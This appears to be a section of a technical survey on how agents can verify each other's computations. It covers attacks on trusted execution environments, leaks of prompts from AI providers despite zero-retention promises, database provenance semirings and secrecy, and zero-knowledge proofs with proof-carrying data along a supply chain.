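| Attack | Products | Cost and access | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under \$1,000, physical access | A signing key for forging attestations |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | \$50, physical access | The ability to corrupt or replay encrypted memory |
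| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under \$1,000, physical access | Cryptographic keys |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | \$159 in parts, one brief visit | On TDX, private memory and forged attestations |
| Mior (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software only | Private memory and forged attestations |

The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that WireTap, an eavesdropping attack, took less than 45 minutes. The researchers used a forged attestation to join the test network of the Secret Network blockchain and received a secret seed. The Hacker News (2025) reports that TEE.fail extended this kind of eavesdropping to DDR5, the memory in current servers.

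Other attacks change what the processor reads. Battering RAM behaves like an ordinary connector until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects protected addresses (The Hacker News, 2025). DDRop makes selected writes disappear, so the processor reads old data as if it were current (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). The old data still decrypts correctly, and these TEEs cannot check that it is the latest version. In the price comparison, a lost write could in principle erase the record that a seller had already used its one permitted question.

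De Meulemeester and colleagues put someone else's sealed TDX machine into debug mode, copied its memory and restored it, leaving its attestation unchanged. They also forged the measurement of a trusted program on a machine of their own. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (Khandelwal, 2026) notes that they showed the first attack only in TDX's default mode. An optional stronger mode protects other people's machines but doesn't stop the forgery.

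*Mior (2026)* describes an attack in which a malicious host interferes with how the processor sets up its memory protection, and can then read sealed machines or forge reports. The attack needs no interposer, so guarding the server room isn't enough if the host is dishonest.

The chip makers mostly reject responsibility for physical attacks. AMD (2025), in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, said it planned no mitigation for TEE.fail because such attacks are out of scope, and Intel (2025) held to the same position. Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, reports that Intel responded to Battering RAM by pointing to an extra encryption feature in some of its processors and urging customers to protect their machines. The researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update could fix Battering RAM.

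That position is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a careful cloud provider and worries mainly about other tenants, but it is much less reassuring for agents with opposing interests. A supplier that runs the joint program in its own building can open the server at any time, and a forged report looks the same as a real one. The buyer should insist on a neutral host and check where the machine is and what it is running. Splitting each input among TEEs from different makers, in different buildings, would force an attacker to break several TEEs.

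### Speed on confidential GPUs

Agents may still accept these risks because the alternatives are so slow. Brossard and colleagues conclude that purely cryptographic methods can't currently match the efficiency of TEEs. A TEE does ordinary arithmetic on unencrypted data inside the chip, and the extra work comes mainly from encrypting data moving between the processor and the graphics chip (GPU).

Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured the overhead of this protection on Nvidia's H100 in 2024. One of them co-founded Phala, which sells private inference. The overhead was below 7% for most typical language model queries, and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. If a token normally takes 30 milliseconds, 7% adds about 2 milliseconds. SIGMA, which uses joint computation, needed at least 23 seconds. Nvidia advertises that its newer Blackwell chips have nearly the same throughput with protection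 on as with it off.

An agent that uses a sealed virtual machine with a GPU has to check both the processor and the GPU. Intel (2026) documents a combined attestation for a sealed virtual machine and Nvidia's H100 or B200. A forged report from the processor would defeat the combination even if the GPU were genuine, because the attacker's program would be handling the data. Outsiders also have limited knowledge of how the GPU's protection works. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified (2025)* reconstructs details that Nvidia's documents mention only briefly or not at all.

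### The value of a promise not to keep data

Most users of rented models rely on a policy such as "zero data retention" instead of encryption during computation or a TEE. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes this policy as a promise not to keep prompts or answers after processing a request. Customers normally can't see whether a provider keeps that promise.

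Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, found a way to catch some violations. Between July and November 2026, his team at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services. The prompts contained unique web links and fake passwords or keys. If a person or program later used one of these, the team could tell which prompt they had read.

The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had broken into three providers, the first in mid-July, and that none of them knew until Dragos told them. Some of the stolen prompts were sent with the zero-retention setting. In the largest breach, the attacker also had requests that the provider had rejected before they reached a model, so deleting prompts afterwards would have been too late.

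Other prompts leaked without a break-in. A Chinese AI lab that Dragos didn't name fetched the links from more than half of the test prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. This also happened when the prompts went through American companies that host the lab's models. One link turned up in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

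An automatic fetch doesn't prove that anyone stored the whole prompt, but a link that reappears after 24 days is hard to explain unless someone did. The method also misses any provider that keeps prompts without using the bait, so prompt retention may well be more common than the results suggest.

In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many providers, announced that it had removed three providers in response to the incidents and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter (2026)* notes that OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December.

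Miller says one of them is apparently Phala, which offers only TEE-based inference. The breached Phala server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and Miller argues that a properly used TEE should have stopped the theft. An agent therefore also has to take a provider's claim to use TEEs on trust, unless it checks an attestation before it sends the prompt.

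## Provenance as a formal record of where a result came from

A remote attestation identifies the program that produced a result, but the buyer also needs to know what data the program used. If the supplier's agent reports that the firm qualifies for a contract, the buyer may ask which certificates and audits that answer depends on, and whether it would still hold if one of them were false.

### Why, where and how

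Database researchers distinguish several kinds of provenance. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) explains them using the example of a travel website with a table of agencies and a table of tours. A query returns the name and phone number of every agency that offers a boat tour. BayTours appears in the result because of its record in the agency table, $a$, and the records of its two boat tours, $b$ and $c$.

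| Kind | What it records | For BayTours |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | Every record that contributed | $a$, $b$, $c$ |
| Why-provenance | Each set of records that is enough for the result | $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,c\}$ |
| How-provenance | How the records combine | $ab + ac$ |
| Where-provenance | The cell from which the query copied a value | The phone number comes from the phone column of $a$ |

Unlike lineage, why-provenance shows that one boat tour would have been enough to produce the result, but it leaves out how often the query uses a record. How-provenance determines why-provenance, but the reverse is not always true. Where-provenance applies only to copied values, so an average has none.

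The record also depends on how the programmer wrote the query. BayTours' name appears in both tables, so one version of the query copies it from the agency table and another from the tour table, although both versions always return the same results. If a supplier's ledger and a certified register contain the same figure, the supplier could write the query so that the record names the register as the source. The two agents should therefore agree on the query as well as the form of the record.

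### The PROV standard

*PROV-DM* (2013), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's standards body, defines a common model for exchanging provenance between systems. Luc Moreau, who had earlier proposed that every participant in a grid computation submit its own account, co-edited it. The model describes the past using three types. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity, and can be a person, a company or a program.

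The supplier could describe its emissions figure of 412 kg like this:

| Statement | PROV relation |
|---|---|
| The calculation used the meter reading | Used |
| The calculation produced the figure | WasGeneratedBy |
| The figure is based on the meter reading | WasDerivedFrom |
| The supplier's program was responsible for the calculation | WasAssociatedWith |
| The program acted for the supplier | ActedOnBehalfOf |

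An entity has fixed aspects, so something that changes can become a new entity. In W3C's example, a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge are two entities. A certificate and its renewed version can also have separate entries, so the record shows which one the supplier relied on.

The third statement in the table doesn't follow from the first two, because an activity can use one thing and produce another without the second being based on the first. For example, a painter may mix a colour and never put it on the canvas. PROV leaves it to whoever writes the record to judge whether one entity derives from another. A record can describe the origin of another record, so the buyer can see who made the claim, but the format gives the buyer no way to check whether the claim is true. The basic relations also don't show whether two sources were both necessary or whether either would have been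 enough.

### Multiplying and adding sources

Suppose a supplier qualifies if it has a carbon certificate, $p$, together with an energy record, $q$, or if it has passed an audit, $r$. Its provenance is then

$$pq + r.$$

In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) introduced a notation that uses multiplication for sources used together and addition for alternatives. They had noticed that databases with missing data, probabilities or duplicate rows all process their annotations in similar ways.

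The labels must belong to a *commutative semiring*, a set with an addition and a multiplication that follow most rules of ordinary arithmetic. The order of terms doesn't matter, multiplication distributes over addition, adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and multiplying by 0 gives 0. Subtraction and division aren't required. The label 0 marks an absent record, and 1 marks a record that nobody needs to track.

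Databases need these rules because they rearrange queries to run them faster. If $s$ is a second energy record, a database may merge the two energy records and then combine the result with the certificate, which gives $p(q+s)$, or combine each record with the certificate and then merge the results, which gives $pq+ps$. The two expressions must be equivalent. Green and colleagues proved that a list of standard rearrangements is valid exactly when the labels form a commutative semiring.

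A buyer can now answer different questions by giving the letters values and choosing what addition and multiplication mean. *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance* (Tannen, 2017) describes all the calculations that this table applies to the supplier.

| Buyer's question | $+$ means | $\times$ means | $p$, $q$, $r$ | $pq+r$ | Without $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do sources I accept support the claim? | or | and | yes, yes, no | yes | no |
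| How much confidence does the best route give? | the larger | product | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| What clearance does a reader need? | the lower level | the higher level | public, confidential, secret | confidential | secret |
| What does the cheapest route cost? | the smaller | sum | \$10, \$8, \$25 | \$18 | \$25 |
| How many routes are there? | sum | product | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |

To calculate confidence, the buyer multiplies the values along the first route, $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, and compares the result with 0.6 for the audit. If the certifier withdraws $p$, the buyer sets it to 0, which removes the first route and leaves 0.6. For secrecy, a reader needs access to both $p$ and $q$ to follow the first route, so that route has the higher of their two levels. Either route is enough, so the reader needs access only to the route with the lower level. An absent source has a secrecy level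 that no reader can access or, in a cost calculation, an infinite cost.

These calculations need more than a list of sources. The expressions $pq+r$, $p(q+r)$ and $pqr$ all contain the same three sources, but only a result with the first expression can still be derived without $p$. Tannen compares tracking joint use alone to keeping a log, and considers it essential to track alternatives as well when deciding whom to trust.

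The 0.72 is the best route's score, not the probability that the supplier qualifies. If the three sources fail independently, at least one route holds with probability $1 - 0.28 \times 0.4 = 0.888$. Multiplying the routes' failure probabilities like this would be wrong for $pq + pr$, because both routes fail if $p$ does. The correct probability there is 0.828, while treating the routes as independent would give 0.871. A database can avoid this mistake by labeling each source with an event instead of a number and calculating the probability at the end. The buyer still has to choose the 0.9 assigned to a certificate.

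### One record for every question

The calculations in the table work because polynomials are the most general commutative semiring. Let $K$ be any other one, such as the confidence scores, and let $v$ give each label a value in $K$. There is exactly one way to extend $v$ to all polynomials that respects addition and multiplication. Green and colleagues call it $\mathrm{Eval}_v$ and prove that, for a query $F$ and a table $R$ with values from $K$,

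$$F(R) = \mathrm{Eval}_v\big(F(\bar R)\big),$$

where $\bar R$ is the same table with an abstract label on each row in place of its value. Running the query on confidence scores therefore gives the same result as running it on labels and filling in the scores afterwards. The query combines annotations only by adding and multiplying, and $\mathrm{Eval}_v$ preserves both operations, so it makes no difference at any step whether the numbers go in before or after.

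In one of their examples, a result has the provenance $2r^2 + rs$. If the table contains five copies of row $r$ and one of row $s$, the polynomial gives $2 \cdot 5^2 + 5 \cdot 1 = 55$, the number of copies of that result the query returns.

The supplier can thus run the query once and give the polynomial to ten buyers, who each apply their own scores and remove the sources they reject. Tannen puts the overhead at about 30% in ORCHESTRA, a data-sharing system that uses this method.

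If two certifiers recognise each other's decisions, a claim can loop between them any number of times, and its provenance becomes an infinite series such as $r + cr + c^2r + \dots$. For confidence, each extra loop multiplies the score by $c$, which cannot raise it, so $r + cr = r$ and the series reduces to $r$. The same rule works for costs and yes-or-no support, but not for counting routes.

The theorem covers only *positive* queries, which select, combine and merge records. A condition such as "has no recorded violation" is not positive, because it depends on a record being absent. Removing the record of a violation should make the supplier qualify, but in all the calculations above, setting a label to 0 can only weaken a claim. Researchers have proposed several ways to add a form of subtraction, which obey different algebraic laws. Tannen said in 2017 that it was still unclear how to track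 negative information.

Totals also need an extension. If the 412 kg is the sum of 300 kg from a meter reading and 112 kg from an invoice, losing the invoice should reduce the total to 300 kg, not delete the total. Later work handles this by attaching a label to each number in the sum.

Provenance is harder to establish when nobody can see how a function works. *A Core Calculus for Provenance* (Acar, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a function that turns 1, 2 and 3 into 6. A record of dependencies shows that the result depends on all three numbers, but the function may have added them, multiplied them, or looked at them and returned 6 regardless.

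This problem is extreme for neural networks. If a language model reads 50 documents before it answers, the only safe polynomial is the product of all 50 labels. Withdrawing one document sets the product to 0, even if the model would have given the same answer without it. Somebody has to run the model again to check whether the answer changes.

### Data that carries its history between firms

The doctoral thesis *Provenance in Distributed Systems* (Souilah, 2013) defines a calculus, a small formal language for describing programs that exchange messages, in which every value carries a history of its movement between principals. When principal $a$ sends a value, the system adds the event $a!$ to the front of the history, and when $a$ receives one, it adds $a?$. Each event also contains the history of the communication channel.

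Suppose the electricity company $e$ sends a meter reading to the supplier $s$, which forwards it to the buyer $b$. Leaving out the channels, the buyer receives the reading with the history

$$b?\,;\; s!\,;\; s?\,;\; e!$$

The latest event is on the left. The buyer can require a value's history to match a pattern before its program accepts the value, such as a pattern requiring that the value started with $e$. Histories also help trace errors. In one of Souilah's examples, a faulty intermediary forwards a message to the wrong recipient, who can see from the history which principals to investigate.

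Souilah proves that these histories are always true. The proof treats each history as a set of claims about the past and compares them with an imaginary log of every event in the system. A new value has an empty history, which contains no claims. Each time a principal sends or receives a value, the same event enters both the log and the value's history, and earlier claims remain true. If every history is correct before a step, they are therefore all correct after it. The thesis also describes a way to check programs before they run. If they pass, every value will satisfy its recipient's pattern, so the system doesn't need to track histories while it runs.

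The theorem assumes a trusted infrastructure that writes the histories and that principals can't tamper with. Firms that run their own software don't have such an infrastructure by default. If $e$ signed its readings, $s$ could not invent one, but $s$ could still choose a favourable old reading or leave a subcontractor out of the history. The calculus also treats values as indivisible, so a principal can forward a value or use it as a channel, but can't calculate with it. The theorem therefore covers how a meter reading passed between principals, but not the 412 that the supplier computes from it.

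True histories can also reveal too much. Souilah compares a system that sends a value directly with one that first passes it between two internal parties. An outside observer cannot tell the two apart without histories, but can easily do so with them. A buyer might learn from a history that the supplier buys a part it was thought to make itself.

Souilah's remedy is a *filter*, which lets a principal choose what each recipient sees. A filter may make a history vaguer, for example by changing "the supplier sent this" to "somebody sent this", but it may never add a claim. The filtered history therefore remains true, though it might be too vague to satisfy the recipient's rules. Firms along the same chain may disagree about what to hide.

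### Disclosure and obfuscation

Acar and colleagues describe failures caused by both missing and exposed provenance. In 2008, Google News displayed an undated story about United Airlines' 2002 near-bankruptcy. Investors panicked, and the share price fell significantly within hours. In 2003, a Word document about British intelligence on Iraq became public with a change history that identified its supposedly secret contributors.

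They use two definitions that James Cheney proposed earlier. Let $t$ be one possible run of a system, $P(t)$ the part of its record that a recipient sees, and $Q$ a yes-or-no question about the run.

- The record *discloses* $Q$ if any two runs with the same $P$ have the same answer to $Q$.
- The record *obfuscates* $Q$ if for every run $t$ there is another run $t'$ with $P(t) = P(t')$ but $Q(t) \neq Q(t')$.

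A record may do neither. For example, the buyer might see only whether the supplier qualifies, while the supplier wants to hide whether it has passed an audit, perhaps because the audit was for a secret customer.

| Possible run | Buyer sees | Audit? |
|---|---|---|
| No valid route | Not qualified | No |
| Certificate and energy record only | Qualified | No |
| Audit only | Qualified | Yes |
| Both routes | Qualified | Yes |

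"Qualified" leaves open whether there was an audit, so the record doesn't disclose this. But "not qualified" shows that there was none, so the record doesn't obfuscate it either. The 2012 conference version of *A Core Calculus for Provenance* adds a weaker property, *positive obfuscation*, which requires only that a "yes" can never be confirmed from the record. The supplier's record has this property, which is enough if only the existence of an audit is sensitive.

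Obfuscation is a weak form of secrecy because a single alternative run satisfies the definition, however unlikely that run is. If 999 in 1,000 qualified suppliers had passed an audit, the buyer could be almost certain that this one had too, and the definition would still hold. Differential privacy, by contrast, limits how much the probabilities can change. The definitions also apply to one recipient at a time, so they don't protect against two buyers comparing what they have seen.

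Keeping the polynomial secret doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the supplier lets the buyer submit confidence scores and returns only the result. The buyer enters 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and gets 0.72. It then sets $p$ to 0 and gets 0.6, so it learns that the audit is enough by itself. The same weakness let a seller find a price limit with seven comparisons.

### A provenance record that leaks a secret

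A record can reveal a secret that the result hides. Acar and colleagues consider this program:

$$\text{if } x \neq 1 \text{ then } (y, y) \text{ else } (z, w)$$

Alice is allowed to see $z$ and $w$, which are both 42, but not $y$ or the confidential value $x$. The program returns $(42, 42)$. From this alone, Alice can't tell which branch the program took, because $y$ could also be 42. If she also receives the where-provenance, she sees that the first 42 came from $z$ and the second from $w$, so $x$ must be 1. A record of dependencies or of the calculation itself would also reveal $x$.

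The most detailed record Acar and colleagues study is a full trace of the program's execution. A recipient with the inputs can replay the trace and confirm that it leads to the stated result. If the trace can also be replayed on different inputs, it gives the same result as the original program would. This makes traces good evidence, but a full trace reveals every branch the program took, so they developed algorithms that cut a trace down, either to the parts that explain a chosen piece of the result or to a version that hides chosen information. They describe these algorithms as partial solutions.

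Chong's *Towards Semantics for Provenance Security* distinguishes keeping data secret from keeping its origin secret. A researcher may be allowed to read the peer reviews of a paper but not learn who wrote them, while a candidate may know who wrote a letter of recommendation but not be allowed to read it. Chong's definitions concern an observer who knows the program, the public inputs and the result, and receives a trace with some parts blanked out.

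*Data security* requires the trace to fit every run with the same public inputs, whatever the secret inputs are. For example, a program might check whether a secret number is odd or even and return 0 in both cases. The result reveals nothing, but a trace that records which branch ran reveals whether the number is even. Blanking out the branch in the trace prevents this. The definition covers only what the trace adds, so a trace can meet it even if the result itself reveals a secret.

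*Provenance security* hides whether a particular input affected the result. If the input did affect it, there must be another run with the same public inputs, result and trace in which it did not, and vice versa. Removing the input's name from the trace isn't always enough. Suppose a published rule requires the supplier to use auditor A for orders above 1,000 tonnes and auditor B for all others, and the order size is public. Even if the supplier deletes every mention of the auditor, the buyer can work out which one it used. In Chong's version of this example, no trace satisfies the definition, not even a blank one. The supplier would have to keep the order size or the rule secret, and Chong warns that it is potentially dangerous to rely on observers not knowing the program.

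Chong left open how to find the most informative trace that is still safe to release. Such a trace may omit steps, and a buyer can't replay the omitted ones. The buyer has to trust the supplier about them, unless the supplier can prove cryptographically that those steps followed the agreed rules.

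## Proving a valid history without revealing it

Signatures and hash chains let the buyer confirm who wrote each entry in the supplier's emissions log and that nobody edited it later, but not that the arithmetic is right. An entry that adds 312 and 100 and gets 402 can still have a valid signature and hash. To find the error by redoing the sum, the buyer would need the supplier's private figures. A zero-knowledge proof lets the supplier show that the sum is right without revealing those figures.

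### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in 1985. A *prover* wants to convince a *verifier* of a statement $x$, and holds a *witness* $w$, private data that makes the statement easy to check. The protocol between them is a zero-knowledge proof if it has these properties:

- *Completeness*: if the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts.
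- *Soundness*: if the statement is false, no cheating prover can make the verifier accept, except with negligible probability.
- *Zero knowledge*: for every verifier there is a simulator that doesn't have $w$ and still produces a conversation that nobody can feasibly tell apart from a real one.

As with secure joint computation, the existence of a simulator means that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

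Soundness is not enough for some statements. Someone with unlimited computing power can open a Pedersen commitment to any figure, so the statement "this commitment has an opening below 500" is always true. The buyer wants to know that the supplier *has* such an opening, which a *proof of knowledge* guarantees. Such a proof requires an *extractor*, a program that can run any successful prover, rewind it if necessary, and obtain the witness from it.

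### Schnorr's protocol in small numbers

Claus Schnorr's 1989 protocol proves knowledge of a secret exponent. Suppose everyone works modulo 23 with $g = 2$. The powers of 2 repeat after 11 steps, so exponents can be reduced modulo 11. The supplier's secret is 7, and its public value is $X = 2^7 = 128 \equiv 13$.

1. The supplier picks a random nonce, 3, and sends $A = 2^3 = 8$.
2. The buyer sends a random challenge, $c = 5$.
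3. The supplier responds with $z = 3 + 5 \cdot 7 = 38 \equiv 5 \pmod{11}$.
4. The buyer checks that $g^z = A \cdot X^c$. The left side is $2^5 = 32 \equiv 9$, and the right side is $8 \cdot 13^5 \equiv 8 \cdot 4 = 32 \equiv 9$.

To see why a cheat fails, suppose a prover that has sent 8 can answer two different challenges, 5 with the response 5 and 2 with the response 6. Subtracting the two equations gives the secret:

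$$x = \frac{5 - 6}{5 - 2} = -1 \cdot 4 \equiv 7 \pmod{11},$$

where dividing by 3 means multiplying by 4, because $3 \cdot 4 \equiv 1$. An extractor can therefore record one response, rewind the prover to the end of step 1 and send another challenge. A prover that doesn't know the secret can answer at most one of the 11 challenges, so it succeeds with probability 1/11. In real groups, with about $2^{256}$ possible challenges, that chance is negligible. The same subtraction punishes carelessness: if an agent uses one nonce twice, anyone who sees both responses can calculate its secret.

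The simulator works backwards, picking the challenge and the response first, say $c = 3$ and $z = 9$, and then calculating the first message that fits, $A = g^z / X^c = 6/12 \equiv 12$. The conversation 12, 3, 9 passes the buyer's check, and producing it doesn't require knowing the 7. Conversations simulated this way have the same distribution as genuine ones. A real prover can't do this because it has to send $A$ before it sees the challenge. The argument assumes the buyer chooses its challenge at random. If a buyer might calculate the challenge from $A$, the protocol needs an extra step, such as having the buyer commit to its challenge beforehand.

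Schnorr's protocol can also prove that a hidden total is correct. Suppose the supplier publishes Pedersen commitments $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ to three log entries, 180, 132 and 100, and a commitment $C$ to their total, 412. Multiplying commitments adds their contents, so in $C/(C_1 C_2 C_3)$ the figures cancel and only a power of $h$ remains. The supplier uses Schnorr's protocol, with $h$ in place of $g$, to prove that it knows the exponent. If the total were wrong, a power of $g$ would also remain, and the supplier would have to solve a discrete logarithm problem to express the result as a power of $h$. However, the buyer has to handle a commitment for every entry, and most calculations are not sums.

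### Replacing the challenge with a hash

In Schnorr's protocol the buyer has to be online to send the challenge. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir removed this requirement in 1986 by letting the prover calculate the challenge as a hash of the conversation so far:

$$c = H(g, X, A).$$

The supplier can now send $A$ and $z$ in one message, and anyone can check them at any time. The Fiat-Shamir proof is also transferable, so the buyer can forward it to its bank. A third party could not rely on a transcript of the interactive version, because anyone can simulate one.

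The hash has to cover everything the prover chooses. *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir*, a discussion on the Vac research forum, contrasts this strong version with a weak one that leaves out the public value $X$. In the weak version, a cheat picks an $A$ whose exponent it doesn't know, computes $c = H(A)$, picks any $z$, and only then sets

$$X = (g^z/A)^{1/c}.$$

The check passes by construction, even though the cheater doesn't know the exponent of $X$. Programmers do make this kind of mistake. In September 2023, an audit of proof-checking software for the Linea blockchain found that the software calculated one challenge before hashing all of the prover's values, which would have let a malicious prover pass off false statements as true. The developers fixed the error the following month.

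### Checking a long computation at one point

A *succinct* proof is much shorter than the computation it covers, and checking it is much faster than repeating the computation. The usual kind is the SNARK, short for succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Argument" means that soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power.

Many SNARKs turn the steps of a computation into polynomials. Take a computation with two steps, $2 \times 3 = 6$ and $6 \times 4 = 24$. The prover finds polynomials whose values at $t = 1$ and $t = 2$ are the numbers in the first and second step:

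$$a(t) = 4t - 2, \qquad b(t) = t + 2, \qquad c(t) = 18t - 12.$$

Both steps are correct exactly when $a(t)\,b(t) - c(t)$ is zero at 1 and at 2, which makes it a multiple of $(t-1)(t-2)$. Here it equals $4(t-1)(t-2)$. The prover commits to the three polynomials and to the quotient, 4. The verifier picks a random point, say 10, and asks for the polynomials' values there, which are 38, 12 and 168. The verifier then checks that $38 \cdot 12 - 168 = 288 = 4 \cdot 9 \cdot 8$.

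If the prover had claimed $6 \times 4 = 25$, no quotient would make the two sides equal as polynomials. Different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so a random point from a large set almost certainly exposes the error. The same method works for a million steps with polynomials of higher degree, and the verifier still checks one point. Further checks confirm that the 6 produced by the first step is the 6 used in the second. To hide the numbers, the prover can add a random multiple of $(t-1)(t-2)$ to each polynomial. This leaves the values at 1 and 2 unchanged but makes the value at the verifier's point random.

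A cheating prover has slightly better odds of success on longer computations. a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* points out that SNARKs based on hash functions can lose about 30 bits of security on a billion-step statement, which leaves less than 100 bits if they use 128-bit numbers. The post comes from the research arm of a venture capital firm that develops its own proof system.

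### Rules that travel with the data

In a supply chain, no single prover knows the whole computation. With *proof-carrying data*, each message carries a short proof that its whole history obeyed an agreed rule. *Proof-Carrying Data and Hearsay Arguments from Signature Cards* (Chiesa and Tromer, 2010) introduced the idea with a simple case. Alice runs a long computation, $y = F(x)$, and publishes the result with a proof. Bob later computes $z = G(y)$. He uses Alice's proof and the record of his own work to make a new proof that $z = G(F(x))$, without running $F$ again. Unlike participants in a secure joint computation, Alice and Bob never have to be online together or know of each other.

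The general version describes a computation as a graph of steps connected by messages. Each step takes incoming messages and local data, including the program and any private inputs, and produces an outgoing message. The designer writes a *compliance predicate* $\Phi$, a rule that takes one step's messages and local data and returns yes or no. A history is compliant if $\Phi$ accepts every step in it.

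The rule can require more than correct arithmetic. Chiesa and Tromer's *Proof-carrying data* (2012) suggests requiring an administrator's signature on the program each party runs. The 2010 paper gives a possible rule for a financial system, that no transaction may increase the total money its parties hold unless the government takes part.

For an outgoing message $z$, each agent proves that it knows local data $w$, incoming messages $z_1, z_2, \dots$ and proofs $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ such that

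$$\Phi(z_1, z_2, \dots;\, w;\, z) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad V(z_i, \pi_i) = 1 \text{ for every } i,$$

where $V$ is the program that checks proofs. An agent at the start of the graph has no incoming proofs and proves only the first part. All the others prove that their own step followed the rule and that they checked valid proofs for everything they received.

### A chain of three firms

Suppose a smelter sells metal to a parts maker, which sells parts to the supplier. They agree on a rule with three conditions. An approved meter company must have signed the firm's own emissions figure for this order, the order number must match the one on the incoming message, and the outgoing total must equal the incoming total plus the firm's own figure.

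| Firm | Receives | Private figure | Sends | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smelter | Nothing | 180 | 180 and $\pi_1$ | Its own step |
| Parts maker | 180 and $\pi_1$ | 132 | 312 and $\pi_2$ | Its own step, and that $\pi_1$ is valid for 180 |
| Supplier | 312 and $\pi_2$ | 100 | 412 and $\pi_3$ | Its own step, and that $\pi_2$ is valid for 312 |

The buyer receives 412 and checks only $\pi_3$. If the parts maker had sent 292 instead of 312, it could not have made a valid $\pi_2$, and the supplier would have noticed before building on that total. With zero-knowledge proofs, the buyer doesn't see the signed readings or learn which firms took part. Each firm still sees the total it receives, so the parts maker learns the smelter's 180.

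The last proof stays short because the supplier proves that it ran the checking program on $\pi_2$ instead of proving the earlier work again. The time this takes grows only with the logarithm of the work behind $\pi_2$. If the smelter's step took a billion operations, the parts maker's proving time depends on the logarithm of that number, about 30, and the supplier's proving time depends on the logarithm of the parts maker's. By Chiesa and Tromer's analysis, earlier work therefore adds almost nothing to proving time after a few steps, and each firm's proving time comes mainly from its own work.

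The rule applies to one step at a time. Chiesa and Tromer chose this because the firms may have forgotten earlier steps and can't know later ones. But the smelter could then attach $\pi_1$ to the same low-carbon metal twice and sell it to two parts makers under one order number, and both chains would comply with the rule. To catch this, the firms would need something outside the chain, such as a shared register of used order numbers.

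The original construction also hides less than the example requires. Chiesa and Tromer state that it is not zero-knowledge, though they saw no fundamental barrier to a zero-knowledge version. Each proof also includes the number of steps on the longest path leading to it, so the buyer would know that the chain had three steps.

### What an accepted proof guarantees

Chiesa and Tromer state the guarantee in terms of extraction. Let $\kappa$ be the security parameter, which sets the sizes of keys and similar values. For every cheating prover of feasible size there is an extractor of feasible size with the following property. If the prover gets $z$ accepted with probability above $1/p(\kappa)$, for some polynomial $p$, then with probability above

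$$\frac{1}{p(\kappa)} - \mu(\kappa),$$

where $\mu$ is negligible, the extractor outputs a complete compliant history that ends in $z$.

Anyone who can produce a valid proof for 412 could therefore also write down signed readings and correct sums that lead to 412. But the supplier could have acted as all three firms itself, unless the rule requires a signature from each firm under a key the buyer recognises.

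Ordinary soundness is too weak for this chain of proofs because it guarantees only that a valid $\pi_2$ *exists*. SNARKs are sound only against provers with limited computing power, so valid proofs of false statements may exist even though nobody can find them. The buyer therefore needs to know that the supplier actually had a valid $\pi_2$, that whoever made it had a valid $\pi_1$, and so on. Chiesa and Tromer call this reliance on earlier proofs "hearsay evidence".

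Chiesa and Tromer made extraction possible with a small signing device, such as a smart card, that each prover holds. The device adds fresh random bits to whatever it receives and signs the result. To make a valid proof, the prover has to submit its witness to the device, so an extractor with access to the device's inputs can read the witness there. The verifier needs only the public key. Everyone has to trust the manufacturer, and the device receives all the private data. That is harmless for a card in the supplier's own office, but Chiesa and Tromer also suggest running the device as an internet service, which would then receive every firm's figures.

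### Depth and the security proof

Later constructions do without the device, but their security proofs become weaker with each step. As Chiesa, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Security Bounds for Proof-Carrying Data from Straightline Extractors*, explain, a typical extractor is polynomially larger than the prover it works on. If a prover of size $n$ requires an extractor of size $n^c$, a history of depth $d$ requires one of size about

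$$n^{c^d}.$$

If $n$ is one million and $c = 2$, the three-firm chain needs an extractor of size $10^{48}$. Brute force breaks a 128-bit scheme in about $10^{38}$ operations, so a security proof that relies on such an extractor gives no useful guarantee. In many constructions, $c$ is also unknown. Designers have usually assumed that the whole chain is as secure as a single proof. The formula leaves that assumption unsupported, though it doesn't describe an attack.

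Chiesa and colleagues showed that the assumption is correct for proofs with a *straightline* extractor, which reads the witness from the prover's queries to an idealised function and never reruns the prover. A cheating prover is then no more likely to succeed with a chain of any length than with one proof. Earlier bounds multiplied the chance of success by the number of steps, so a million steps reduced the guaranteed security by about 20 bits. For the hash-based systems that blockchains use, the result covers only an idealised version whose proofs are not short. Chiesa and colleagues conjecture that the real version is no easier to attack.

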